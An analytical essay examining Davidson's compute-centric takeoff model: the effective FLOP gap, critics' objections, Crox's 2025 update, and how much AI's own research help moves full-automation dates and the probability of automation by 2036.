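The best guess for the gap also depends on the training requirement. Davidson would choose a gap of two to three orders of magnitude for a requirement of 1e30 FLOP, and five to six for 1e38 or more. In the Monte Carlo run, the median gap falls to 3.3 orders of magnitude, because many combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap would mean AI could already do more than it does.

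### Averaging lower bounds

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external review of the report, rates the evidence for the gap as one of the report's most serious problems. The reviewer first objects to using evidence from within one kind of task, such as Go. The gap is the distance between tasks that are easy for AI and tasks that are hard for it, and progress at Go is little evidence of that distance. AI had already passed the best people in some fields when it had barely begun to compete in others. The Go figure may also be too high, since only the very best players earn a living from the game and the range from amateur to champion is mostly irrelevant to the economy.

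The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combines the estimates. The brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, on which a more intelligent system is better at everything. If AI also has particular strengths and weaknesses, the gap between its easiest and hardest tasks must be larger. The comparisons therefore give lower bounds, and the reviewer argues that Davidson should use the highest one instead of the average. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, the average of 3.5 contradicts the second argument.

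The report is vulnerable to this criticism. It says that the brain comparisons underestimate the gap, since someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head but a calculator can. Yet according to a footnote, a weighted average of the estimates helped to produce the figure of four orders of magnitude. The reviewer would put more weight on differences between kinds of task, and thinks some of these could add up. If language tasks span four orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI learns by trial and error need four more, the whole range could exceed eight.

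This doesn't prove that four is too low. Automating only part of a job is difficult, which is a reason for a smaller gap, and Davidson gave that reason a high weight. The supposed lower bounds are also uncertain estimates, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. But the average is a poor reason for choosing four, and correcting the error would probably widen the gap, giving the research feedback more time to act.

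### The schedule for the other tasks

The gap and the training requirement fix only two points, 20% and 100%. The model needs to know how much effective compute is enough for every other share of tasks, and the *Takeoff speeds report* admits to "a pretty hacky method" for filling them in. If T is the training requirement and G is the gap, the code first calculates

u = G^(1/7)

and then divides T by a fixed power of u for each share of tasks. With T = 1e36 and G = 1e4, u is about 3.73, and the schedule is as follows.

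| Share of tasks AI can do | Formula | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | T | 1e36 |
| 50% | T/u^4 | 5.2e33 |
| 20% | T/u^7 | 1e32 |
| 10% | T/u^8.5 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | T/u^9.5 | 3.7e30 |
| Just above 0% | T/u^10.5 | 1e30 |

The model interpolates linearly between these points on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. This puts wake-up (6% of tasks) at about 5e30 FLOP.

The powers of u are the same for every gap, so the input that sets the distance from 20% to 100% automation also sets the distance from the first tasks to 20%, which is always half as many orders of magnitude (here two instead of four). Davidson did not think this was realistic. He expected the distance from about 1% to 20% to be roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, or larger, and seems to have chosen the schedule partly for convenience.

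### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

If the training requirement stays fixed, a wider gap between the easy tasks and the hardest ones means that the easy tasks are easier, while the hardest are no harder than before. The next table applies the schedule to a requirement of 1e36 FLOP.

| Gap | First tasks | Wake-up (6%) | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1e36 | 1e36 | 1e36 | 1e36 |
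| 1e2 | 1e33 | 2e33 | 1e34 | 7e34 |
| 1e4 | 1e30 | 5e30 | 1e32 | 5e33 |
| 1e6 | 1e27 | 1e28 | 1e30 | 4e32 |

With a gap of 1e6, AI can do half of the tasks at 4e32 FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude below the requirement for full automation, and it then helps developers cover the rest. With a gap of 1e2, people have to cover most of that distance themselves.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that a gap that shortens the crossing from 20% to 100% automation by two years also delays full automation by about three years, which implies that the 20% point comes about five years later. In the model, a fast crossing is therefore a sign of early full automation only if the training requirement is also lower.

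As the gap approaches zero, partial automation disappears. AI goes from doing almost nothing to doing everything once the largest training run is close to the requirement for full automation. AI then becomes able to help with research too late to bring full automation forward, except where the model makes research tasks easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Narrowing the gap also delays wake-up, the point at which investors start spending more on chips and research. In the table, shrinking the gap from 1e4 to 1e2 moves wake-up from 5e30 FLOP to 2e33 FLOP. Part of the delay in full automation therefore comes from later human investment, so comparing wide and narrow gaps overstates how much AI's own research contributes.

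### When harder last tasks make the first ones easier

One critic of the model found an odd side effect of the schedule by reading the code. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks are harder than expected but does not change the estimate for 20% of tasks, the requirement and the gap both rise by the same factor, and u increases. Because the effective compute for 5% of tasks is the 20% figure divided by u^2.5, the earliest tasks then become easier in the model.

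The critic tested this with two scenarios. In the first, language models are still enough for 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, but the last tasks turn out to need much larger training runs based on trial and error. This raises the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP and widens the gap from 1e4 to 1e7. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years *earlier*, because the effective compute needed for 6% of tasks falls from about 5e30 FLOP to 5e29. At the model's original growth rate of roughly 2.5 times a year, developers take about two and a half years to increase effective compute tenfold.

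The early tasks can become easier to automate even when the forecaster makes automating both 20% and 100% of tasks harder. The critic started from AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, a requirement of 3e29 and a gap of 1e2, and raised them to 1e33 and 1e5. AI then needs about three times as much effective compute to automate 20% of tasks, but wake-up still comes earlier.

In the second story, AI that can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP needs only an algorithmic trick to do all of them. The requirement for full automation falls by four orders of magnitude to 1e32 FLOP, and the gap nearly disappears. Even though developers have much less ground to cover, full automation comes only a little over a year sooner in the model. This is because the early tasks now need almost 1e32 FLOP as well, which delays wake-up by three years and removes most of AI's help before that point.

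The critic rewrote the schedule so that changing the effective compute for the hardest tasks doesn't change it for the easiest. The new version sets the effective compute for 10%, 5% and 0% of tasks at fixed fractions of the 20% figure (0.139, 0.037 and 0.01, respectively). It gives the same figures as the original for Davidson's best guess.

| Result | Original schedule | Rewritten schedule |
|---|---|---|
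| Harder last tasks: wake-up | About 2.5 years earlier | Unchanged |
| Harder last tasks: time from 20% to 100% | 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Algorithmic trick: wake-up | 3 years later | Unchanged |
| Algorithmic trick: full automation | A little over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| Algorithmic trick: time from 20% to 100% | Just over 9 months | About 0.1 years longer |

The second story is the cleaner test because the difference of more than two years in the date of full automation comes from an assumption about early tasks that the story leaves out. In the first story, the rewritten schedule changes the middle as well as the beginning. It puts 50% of tasks at about 5e36 FLOP, compared with 1e35 in the original, which accounts for some of the extra time between 20% and 100%.

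Davidson, who commented on a draft of the critique, replied that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they should, other things being equal, lie closer together below 20% too. This is reasonable if the gap is narrow for a general reason, such as the difficulty of automating part of any job, but less convincing if the reason concerns only the hardest tasks, as in both stories. The critic answered that the gap is a separate input because tasks may be more tightly bunched in one part of the range than in another.

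Neither schedule is based on measurements of which tasks AI can do at each level of training. When the critic lengthened the early part of the schedule to match Davidson's own view of the distance from 1% to 20%, full automation came a little over two years sooner. The schedule below 20% therefore affects the forecast about as much as some of the inputs users can change in the playground, but the playground has no separate setting for it.

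### When a slower crossing doesn't mean an earlier date

Davidson presented "slower takeoff → earlier AGI timelines", for a fixed training requirement, as a lesson that holds even for people who reject the compute-centric framework. The critic accepts that this follows from the model when a user changes only the gap. In the real world, though, whatever makes the gap slow to cross may also affect other inputs.

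If organisations find it hard to use AI for anything beyond the easiest 20% of tasks, that is a reason to widen the gap. But the same difficulties would probably also make AI a worse substitute for the people who do the remaining tasks, and make it less practical to run AI for longer in place of a larger training run. To represent this, the critic raised the gap from 1e4 to 1e7, lowered the substitution parameter rho from −0.5 to −1.25, and switched off the trade-off between training and running AI. Crossing the gap then took longer and full automation came *later*, with the training requirement still at 1e36. The change in rho has a large effect even on its own. With half of the research tasks automated, unlimited AI work could raise research input at most 3.5 times instead of eight.

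The Monte Carlo run allows for one such connection, because wide gaps tend to occur with high training requirements. But that doesn't apply to the critic's example, in which the requirement is fixed and the other inputs change. The wider-gap result describes the effect of one input in the model, so it doesn't mean that someone who learns the crossing will be slow should expect full automation sooner.

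The critic makes a similar objection to Davidson's claim that the crossing won't take more than ten years unless full automation is very hard. Davidson found it difficult to make the model produce such a long crossing with a training requirement below about 1e38 FLOP. He also argued that AI was already improving quickly and would probably improve faster after reaching 20% automation. But a shortage of good data could delay automation of the harder tasks after AI had mastered the easy ones, and disappointed investors might then spend less. The crossing could therefore take more than a decade even with a modest training requirement. The model can't show this because it has no input for data and doesn't allow investment to fall after wake-up.

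## Full-automation dates with and without the feedback

AI affects the Full Takeoff Model's forecast in several places, so a version "without the feedback" can leave out more or less of what AI does:

- No AI work in research. People do all the hardware and software research. AI still helps to produce goods and services, which raises GDP and the amount of money available for chips.
- No AI effect on GDP either. AI does no work at all, but demonstrations still convince people of its value. Wake-up therefore happens as before, and human investment speeds up.
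- No wake-up either. Investment keeps growing at its earlier rates however capable AI becomes. This is close to Bio Anchors, where spending, chips and algorithms improve on a schedule fixed in advance.

Full automation comes later in these cases, but it still arrives in all of them because chips and algorithms keep improving and training budgets keep growing.

Most published figures exclude AI's work in both research and the rest of the economy but include wake-up. The instructions for the public code of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* list single runs, comparisons of conservative and aggressive inputs, and Monte Carlo runs, but no run with the feedback switched off. Dates for the other cases therefore have to be worked out by arithmetic.

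### Twelve years or five

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks takes about 12 years to become able to automate all of them if only human investment drives progress. It takes about 5 years if AI also does the work it is capable of.

The 12-year figure accounts for bottlenecks that Davidson's simpler 8-year estimate for this crossing leaves out. Comparing the 8 years with the final 5 would therefore underestimate AI's contribution.

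Most of the acceleration comes near the end. The next table gives median doubling times from the Monte Carlo run.

| Time before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Algorithmic efficiency doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 years | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
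| 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

These figures combine AI's work with faster human investment. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would give algorithms a doubling time of about 2.2 years after wake-up. Algorithmic progress five years before full automation is therefore no faster than people could manage alone, but the pace in the last two years depends on AI. The figures for world output are probably too optimistic because the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it.

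### The comparison with Bio Anchors

Davidson estimates that AI systems that can't yet do everything bring full automation forward by about six years compared with Bio Anchors, through their effects on both GDP and research. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run brings it forward by about another two years.

Davidson compares the two models' dates for three training requirements, each with its own effective FLOP gap.

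| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 3 orders of magnitude | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 1e36 FLOP | 4 orders of magnitude | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 1e39 FLOP | 6 orders of magnitude | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

The published version of the last row lists a shift of 8 years, but its two dates are 12 years apart. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, so this row is weak evidence that the feedback matters more when the requirement is high. A larger effect is still plausible, since a wider gap gives AI longer to help with research.

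The six-year difference in the middle row is a net figure. AI's help and faster growth in training budgets together bring the date forward by about eight years, and other parts of the Full Takeoff Model push it back by about two. It is a coincidence that Davidson also credits six years to AI's help.

The dates in the table are also for different targets. The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, which Davidson assumes takes a tenth as much effective compute as full automation. The table therefore understates the shift, as a footnote in Open Philanthropy's version of the summary notes.

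In the table, three extra orders of magnitude delay the Bio Anchors date by 7 years between the first and second rows and by 12 years between the second and third. That is 2.3 to 4 years per order, so one more order would move the middle date from 2050 to roughly 2052 to 2054. Davidson's Bio Anchors median for full automation, 2053, falls within this range. When both forecasts are for full automation, the Full Takeoff Model's date is therefore 8 to 10 years earlier, rather than 6.

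Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, describes the move from 2053 to 2043 as the result of adding recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. Davidson's breakdown attributes only about six of those ten years to that change.

### Why the published dates differ

Sources on the Full Takeoff Model give its date for full automation as 2040, 2043, 2044 or 2045. All four forecasts include the feedback, which explains little of the difference between them.

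| Date | Source | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Playground with its original inputs | Single run |
| 2043 | Davidson's summary | Monte Carlo median |
| 2044 | Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors | Single run |
| 2045 | *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* | Monte Carlo median |

The gap between the two single runs probably comes from thinking time. A trained AI system often does better with more computation on each problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times as large. Developers could therefore reach full automation with a smaller system than they would otherwise need, by running it for longer on each problem.

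Davidson thought this trade-off could shrink the necessary training run by one to three orders of magnitude, and found that including it moves the best-guess date about five years earlier. Five years before 2044 is 2039, close to the playground's 2040. The simplest explanation is that the playground includes the trade-off and the 2044 run doesn't. The 2043 median also includes it, since Davidson lists it among the reasons that median is earlier than the Bio Anchors one.

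The two medians seem to come from different versions of the inputs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a later median date and a longer median crossing, 3.6 years instead of 2.9. Several details changed as Davidson and Epoch AI worked on the model. Davidson's summary puts wake-up at 6% of tasks in the main text and at 3% in a footnote, and the playground measures algorithms against those of 2022 instead of 2020. The summary also uses the conservative and aggressive values as limits on the random inputs, whereas Epoch AI's instructions for the public code treat them as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so one draw in ten falls outside them.

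Differences of this size are a third or more of the effect of AI's help. Comparing a date with the feedback from one version to a date without it from another would be misleading, so each estimate below uses a single version and changes only what AI does.

### Approximate dates without the feedback

The following dates are rough arithmetic from published figures, not simulation results. They start from the run that reaches full automation in 2044.

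Davidson estimates that AI's help brings full automation forward by six years, so it would come in 2050 if AI did no work but wake-up still happened. The crossing times give 2051, assuming AI reaches 20% automation in the same year but then takes seven years longer to reach 100%. AI would also reach 20% a little later without the feedback, because the feedback already helps slightly before that point. A range of 2050 to 2052 covers these estimates.

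Suppose instead that AI does no research but still helps to produce goods and services. No published figure separates the effect of this work from the effect of AI's research, but the simple formula for combining people and AI gives a rough idea of their sizes. When AI can do half of all tasks, its work outside research adds about 25 percentage points to the yearly growth of chip spending. Its work in software research raises the growth of research input from 25% to 62.5% a year. With returns to research of 1.25, that eventually adds about 47 percentage points to the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. Its work in hardware research adds further growth, but slowly.

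On these numbers, AI's effect on GDP accounts for at most about a third of Davidson's six years, so its work in research accounts for at least four. That puts full automation between 2048 and 2051.

Removing wake-up as well delays full automation by at least the two years that Davidson attributes to faster growth in training budgets, which gives 2052 to 2054. The delay could be longer, because the number of research staff would also grow more slowly. Bio Anchors has no wake-up and gives the same range when adjusted to the same target.

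| What the simulation leaves out | Approximate date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2044 |
| AI's work in research | 2048–2051 |
| AI's work in research and its effect on GDP | 2050–2052 |
| AI's work in research, its effect on GDP, and wake-up | 2052–2054 |

In the playground's original run, AI goes from 20% to 100% automation between 2036 and 2040. If AI's help makes this transition 2.5 times as fast, it would take ten years without that help, and full automation would come in about 2046.

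The same subtraction doesn't work for the Monte Carlo medians. Simulations with early dates tend to have low training requirements and narrow gaps, so AI has less time to help and brings the date forward by fewer years than in simulations with late dates. Adding six years to the 2043 median would assume the same effect in every simulation.

### Crox's update

All these dates depend on growth rates and a training requirement from 2023. In 2025, John Crox revised both in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* and ran the playground with each change separately, then with both together.

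| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | Late 2034 |
| Training requirement of 2e32 FLOP instead of 1e36 | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

To get the faster growth, Crox raised the inputs that people control. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Crox kept the returns to software research at 1.25 and calculated that research input would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to produce that improvement, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Crox also raised the growth in the share of chips used for the largest training run from 55% to 150% a year, and the growth in the share of the world's resources going to hardware research from 1% to 14%.

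This approach treats all of the recent progress as human progress. If AI tools already produced some of the threefold improvement, the playground would count their help twice, once in the raised human inputs and again in the feedback. The error is probably small for the years Epoch AI's estimate covers. Astral Codex Ten writes that even in 2026 recursive self-improvement has "barely begun" to have effects, and concludes that it can't explain why AI has advanced faster than Cotra expected.

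Astral Codex Ten attributes most of Cotra's error to algorithms, which Cotra and Davidson expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition that tracked how much computation was needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The article's totals differ somewhat from Crox's (it gives expected growth of 3.6-fold a year and actual growth of 10.7-fold), but its conclusion is the same. Davidson had also warned that a less cautious assumption about algorithms would bring the date forward by two to five years, which is close to what Crox found for faster growth as a whole.

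The requirement of 2e32 FLOP rests on the guess that 2024 AI systems could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. The date is not very sensitive to this guess. If the true figure was 1% and the distance from 1% to 100% is still six orders of magnitude, Crox calculates a requirement of about 5e32 FLOP. At 12-fold annual growth, developers would reach that less than five months later. The distance to 100% matters much more, because two additional orders of magnitude would take almost two years even at that speed, and longer if growth slowed.

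The effect of lowering the requirement also agrees with Davidson's own results. Crox lowered it by 3.7 orders of magnitude, which moved the date eight years earlier, or about 2.2 years per order. In Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model's dates change by two years per order. When Davidson reran the Monte Carlo simulations with a median requirement five orders lower, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033, again about two years per order.

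Crox's changes save about five and eight years separately but only about eleven together, because lowering the requirement removes orders of magnitude that developers would have covered faster when growth is fast. If 12-fold growth could continue indefinitely, developers would cover 3.7 orders of magnitude in 3.4 years, so the lower requirement would save only that much time. It still saves about six years in the fast-growth runs, probably mainly because the model limits the largest training run to 10% of the world's computing power. After developers reach that limit, they have to wait for more and better chips.

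### Why faster growth leaves fewer years to save

Faster growth shortens the wait for full automation, but it also reduces the number of years that AI's help can save. If the gap is G orders of magnitude, effective compute grows by g orders a year without AI's help, and that help makes the crossing s times as fast, then

years saved = (G/g) × (1 − 1/s)

At s = 2.5, the second bracket equals 0.6, so the feedback always saves 60% of the original crossing time. If the original crossing is short, that saves few years. The next table applies the formula to a gap of four orders of magnitude.

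| Growth of effective compute without AI's help | Crossing without help | Crossing with help | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 10 years | 4 years | 6 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 7.2 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 3.9 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 |
| 12-fold a year | 3.7 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 |

The feedback brings full automation forward by about six years at the original playground's growth rate, in line with Davidson's estimate, and by about two years at Crox's rate, although the loop is just as strong.

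The speed-up may also be smaller than 2.5-fold when human investment grows quickly. In the original settings, automating half of the tasks raises the growth of software research input from 25% to 62.5% a year, 2.5 times as fast. In Crox's settings, human input already grows 2.4-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 88%. If the computing power that AI uses for research grows 12-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 248%, research input grows at the average of the two rates, 168%. That is only 1.9 times as fast as with people alone. If the whole crossing sped up by that factor, AI would save about 1.8 years.

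A direct extrapolation from 2024 gives a similar result. Crox estimated that the best systems of that year had about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, 5.3 orders of magnitude below the lower requirement. At 12-fold growth a year, developers would close that gap in 4.9 years and reach full automation in late 2029. The playground's date with the feedback is late 2028, one year earlier. At the original 2.5-fold growth, closing the gap would take about 13 years, until early 2038. The playground's date is 2032, so the feedback brings full automation forward by about six years.

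Crox estimates that in the central scenario, AI's help brings full automation forward by one to two years, and that full automation would arrive by about 2030 even without that help.

| Inputs | With the feedback | Approximate date without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original playground | 2040 | 2046 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 | 2037 or later |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 | 2038 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 | Late 2029 to early 2031 |

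The figures in the right-hand column again come from arithmetic rather than simulation, and the second row is the least certain. By the mid-2030s the largest training run would probably have reached its maximum share of the world's chips, so growth would be well below 12-fold and AI's help would bring full automation forward by more than two years.

The same could happen sooner if money runs short. Crox expects that companies can keep expanding training at the recent pace only until about 2030, when the data centres for training and running a new generation of AI would together cost close to $1 trillion. In the central scenario, growth in physical computation slows from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year by 2029, while algorithms keep improving about 3-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes 4.6 years to cross without AI's help, and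 a 2.5-fold speed-up saves 2.7 of those years. The feedback saves the most time when investment growth slows, provided that AI can already do much of the research.

Much of the feedback's effect also comes too late to bring full automation forward. In Crox's run with both changes, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, but three quarters of that growth comes in the year afterwards. That later growth matters a great deal for how soon AI would far surpass people.

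### Crox's scenarios and the end of 2026

Besides the playground runs, Crox described three scenarios year by year, using spreadsheets with preset growth rates because the playground isn't suited to precise yearly adjustments. The spreadsheets leave out AI's contribution to research until about a year before full automation, when Crox adds a speed-up by hand. Crox accepts that this slightly underestimates progress in the preceding years. Readers therefore can't use the scenarios to measure the feedback, but they can compare the predictions with events.

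| Scenario | AI research tasks that AI could do in 2024 | Distance from 1% to 100% | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 orders of magnitude | 2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 orders of magnitude | About 2035 |

The aggressive scenario is wrong about the date, since in December 2026 AI can't do all of the economy's cognitive tasks and people still direct AI research. But some of its earlier signs have appeared. Crox expected papers in mathematics and computer science for which AI had done most of the research, and such papers now exist. AI's success in these fields evidently came well before the ability to do every kind of office work, as one would expect if the effective FLOP gap is wider than the scenario assumes.

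The conservative scenario assumes a serious slowdown, with training runs growing by only a factor of 1,000 between GPT-4 in 2023 and 2035. Crox compares it to an "AI winter", a period when progress and investment largely stop. No such slowdown has begun. Astral Codex Ten finds that the relationship between computation and ability had mostly held as of 2026.

In the central scenario, AI can do more than 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, and wake-up happens during that year. Crox nevertheless expected people to do most of the important work in 2026 and 2027, with AI's help barely changing the overall pace. Events so far are compatible with that, but they are a weak test because nobody has a direct measure of the share of research tasks that AI could do. Shares of 10% and 20% would also be hard to tell apart by their effects, because at the lower limit they raise research input by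 factors of only 1.11 and 1.25.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, starts from newer data and puts near-complete automation of AI research about four years after Crox's central date of 2028. The forecast uses deliberately conservative assumptions, including that AI never does quite all of the research.

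In Crox's central scenario, AI should be able to do half of the tasks in AI research by the end of 2027. In the Full Takeoff Model, that much automation at least doubles research input, which should be much easier to detect than an increase of a quarter.

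## How much of the probability by 2036 comes from the feedback

In Davidson's Monte Carlo run, full automation has about a 29% chance of arriving by the start of 2036. Some of the early dates depend on AI doing part of the research, but neither Davidson's summary nor the website's page of Monte Carlo results includes a run without that help. By a rough estimate from the published percentiles, AI's work accounts for about a third of the 29%, though the share could be as low as a seventh or as high as three fifths.

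The year 2036 comes from a 2016 claim by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was more than 10%. Cotra later gave probabilities for 2036 to evaluate that claim.

### Drawing the inputs

For most inputs, each of the 10,000 simulations draws a value from either the range below Davidson's best guess or the range above it. Within each range, the draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale. If a range runs from 1 to 100, for example, a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100.

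Different kinds of investment growth are strongly correlated with each other. The training requirement has a medium correlation with the effective FLOP gap, because the hardest tasks may need a compute-intensive training method that easy tasks don't. It also has a medium correlation with investment growth, because investors can raise spending faster from a low base. Low requirements therefore tend to occur with narrow gaps and fast spending growth.

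Davidson thinks these correlations are probably too strong, which would produce too many very early and very late dates. But no input can fall outside the range between its conservative and aggressive values, which makes extreme dates less common. It isn't clear which error is larger.

When a set of inputs implies that AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, the program redraws every input except the training requirement. Davidson does not redraw the requirement because Cotra had already made low values less likely for the same reason, and rejecting them again would count the evidence twice.

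A low requirement therefore stays in the sample, but mostly with a narrow gap. Suppose the requirement is 1e29 FLOP and the largest training run so far used 3e24. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the model's schedule makes 5% of tasks automatable at about 4e23 FLOP, which developers have already passed, so the program rejects the set. At this requirement it accepts only gaps of up to about three orders of magnitude, compared with almost eight at a requirement of 1e36.

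### From percentiles to a probability for 2036

*Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website, lists the dates by which given shares of the simulations had reached each level of automation. The dates are in decimal years, so 2032.7 is September 2032.

| Share of simulations | AI can automate 20% of tasks by | AI can automate all tasks by | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2024.8 | 2025.7 | 0.9 years |
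| 10% | 2027.7 | 2029.6 | 1.9 years |
| 20% | 2030.0 | 2032.7 | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 2038.3 | 2043.3 | 5.0 years |
| 80% | 2058.8 | 2070.3 | 11.5 years |

The start of 2036 is 3.3 years into the 10.6 years between the 20% and 50% dates for full automation. If the simulations are evenly spread over that period, the probability is

20% + 30% × 3.3/10.6 ≈ 29%

By the end of 2036, the probability would be about 32%. Spreading it evenly over the years probably makes both figures slightly too low, because later years add less probability than earlier ones. The probability rises by 3.2 percentage points a year between the 10% and 20% dates, 2.8 between the 20% and 50% dates, and 1.1 between the 50% and 80% dates.

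The choice of model version makes a larger difference. If every percentile were 1.7 years later, to match the 2045 median in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the chance of full automation by 2036 would be about 25%.

The 29% also comes from the model and is not Davidson's personal probability. He adjusted the model's results by eye to allow for sudden jumps in AI's abilities and delays in using new systems, but he gave adjusted figures only for how long it takes to go from 20% to 100% automation.

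About 4% of the simulations reach full automation by December 2026, which hasn't happened. Leaving these out lowers the probability of full automation by 2036 from 29% to about 27%. A full update would also have to account for effective compute, which has grown faster since 2023 than Davidson expected, making early dates more likely. The estimates below use the published distribution without either adjustment.

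### Delaying every simulation by the same amount

The simplest way to estimate the probability without AI's help is to delay full automation by the same number of years in every simulation. In the original run, full automation has an 11% chance of arriving by the start of 2030. With a six-year delay, that becomes an 11% chance by the start of 2036.

Davidson estimates that AI's help brings the best-guess date forward by six years. But the best-guess run takes about five years to go from 20% to 100% automation, while the median simulation in the Monte Carlo run takes only 2.9. If AI's help makes this transition 2.5 times as fast, the median transition would take about 7.3 years without it, a delay of about 4.4 years. A one-year transition would take 2.5 years without it, a delay of 1.5 years.

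| Delay in every simulation | Latest finish in the original run | Probability by 2036 | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Start of 2036 | 29% | – |
| 1.5 years | Mid-2034 | 25% | 4 |
| 4.4 years | August 2031 | 16% | 13 |
| 6 years | Start of 2030 | 11% | 18 |

AI's work accounts for 4 to 18 of the 29 percentage points, depending on the delay. A small change in the delay has a large effect because full automation has about a 3% chance of arriving in each year of the early 2030s.

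### Why the early simulations matter most

Removing AI's help can lower the probability of full automation by 2036 only by delaying simulations that would have reached it before then. A simulation that finishes in 2060 with AI's help doesn't affect the probability, whether it would finish in 2065 or 2090 without it. A simulation that finishes in 2027 would still meet the deadline after a six-year delay. The drop in probability therefore depends mostly on simulations that finish between about 2030 and 2036, so it should be estimated from their delay rather than the delay in the best-guess run or the median simulation.

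These simulations tend to cross from 20% to 100% automation quickly, partly because many have low training requirements and the program rejects combinations of low requirements and wide gaps. Developers can also raise the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run. In 2023 Davidson estimated that this share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 only one or two would remain. Human investment alone increases the effective compute of the largest run by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is growing, and by about 0.4 once it reaches its limit. A simulation with a narrow gap and an early date can therefore complete most of the crossing at the faster rate, before AI has done much research.

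The percentiles show roughly how short the early crossings are. In the table of Monte Carlo results, the gap between the dates of 20% and full automation is 1.9 years at the 10th percentile, 2.7 at the 20th and 5.0 at the 50th. These gaps aren't the crossing times of particular simulations, since one that reaches 20% automation early may cross slowly and finish late. For the same reason, the simulations that finish first have, on average, crossings no longer than the gaps suggest. For all simulations that finish before 2036, the average crossing is at most a little over two years.

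A better estimate therefore multiplies each difference by the same factor instead of adding the same delay to each. With a factor of 2.5, the crossing at the 10% level ends in mid-2032 instead of 2029.6, and the crossing at the 20% level ends in late 2036 instead of 2032.7. The probability of full automation by the start of 2036 is then about 18%, so AI's work accounts for about 11 percentage points.

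The factor of 2.5 is uncertain. Davidson ran five scenarios with and without automation, and their ratios range from 1.7, which gives a probability of 23%, to 4.5, which gives 10%. The scenario with the highest ratio is less relevant than its early date suggests, because it takes 3.7 years to cross even with AI's help, longer than the typical simulation that finishes before 2036. The scenario with the fastest crossing has a ratio of 2.3, close to 2.5.

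AI also helps with AI research before it can do 20% of the tasks in the economy. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, it can do 20% of research tasks about a year earlier, and lengthening the time from that point to full automation lowers the estimated probability of full automation by 2036 from 18% to 16%.

All of these figures exclude both AI's effect on GDP and its work in research. If research accounts for two thirds of the delay, switching off only the research feedback would leave about a 21% chance of full automation by 2036, 8 percentage points lower than in the original run. Research probably accounts for more than two thirds in the early simulations, because extra GDP has less time to turn into extra chips. The research feedback therefore probably contributes between 8 and 11 of the 29 percentage points.

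### The run with lower training requirements

Davidson repeated the Monte Carlo run with a median training requirement of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36. Full automation then comes much sooner.

| Share of simulations | Median requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement of 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
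| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

In the second run, the probability of full automation by the start of 2036 is about 57%. The median crossing takes 1.7 years. If it would take 2.5 times as long without AI's help, losing that help would add about 2.6 years. Delaying every simulation by that amount lowers the probability to about 48%. A delay of 1.5 years lowers it to 52%, and a delay of six years lowers it to 28%.

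Lowering the median requirement adds about 27 percentage points to the probability of full automation by 2036. AI's help adds 11 points by the best estimate and 18 by the highest. With the lower requirements and a six-year delay in every simulation, full automation by 2036 is still almost as likely as in the original run with AI's help.

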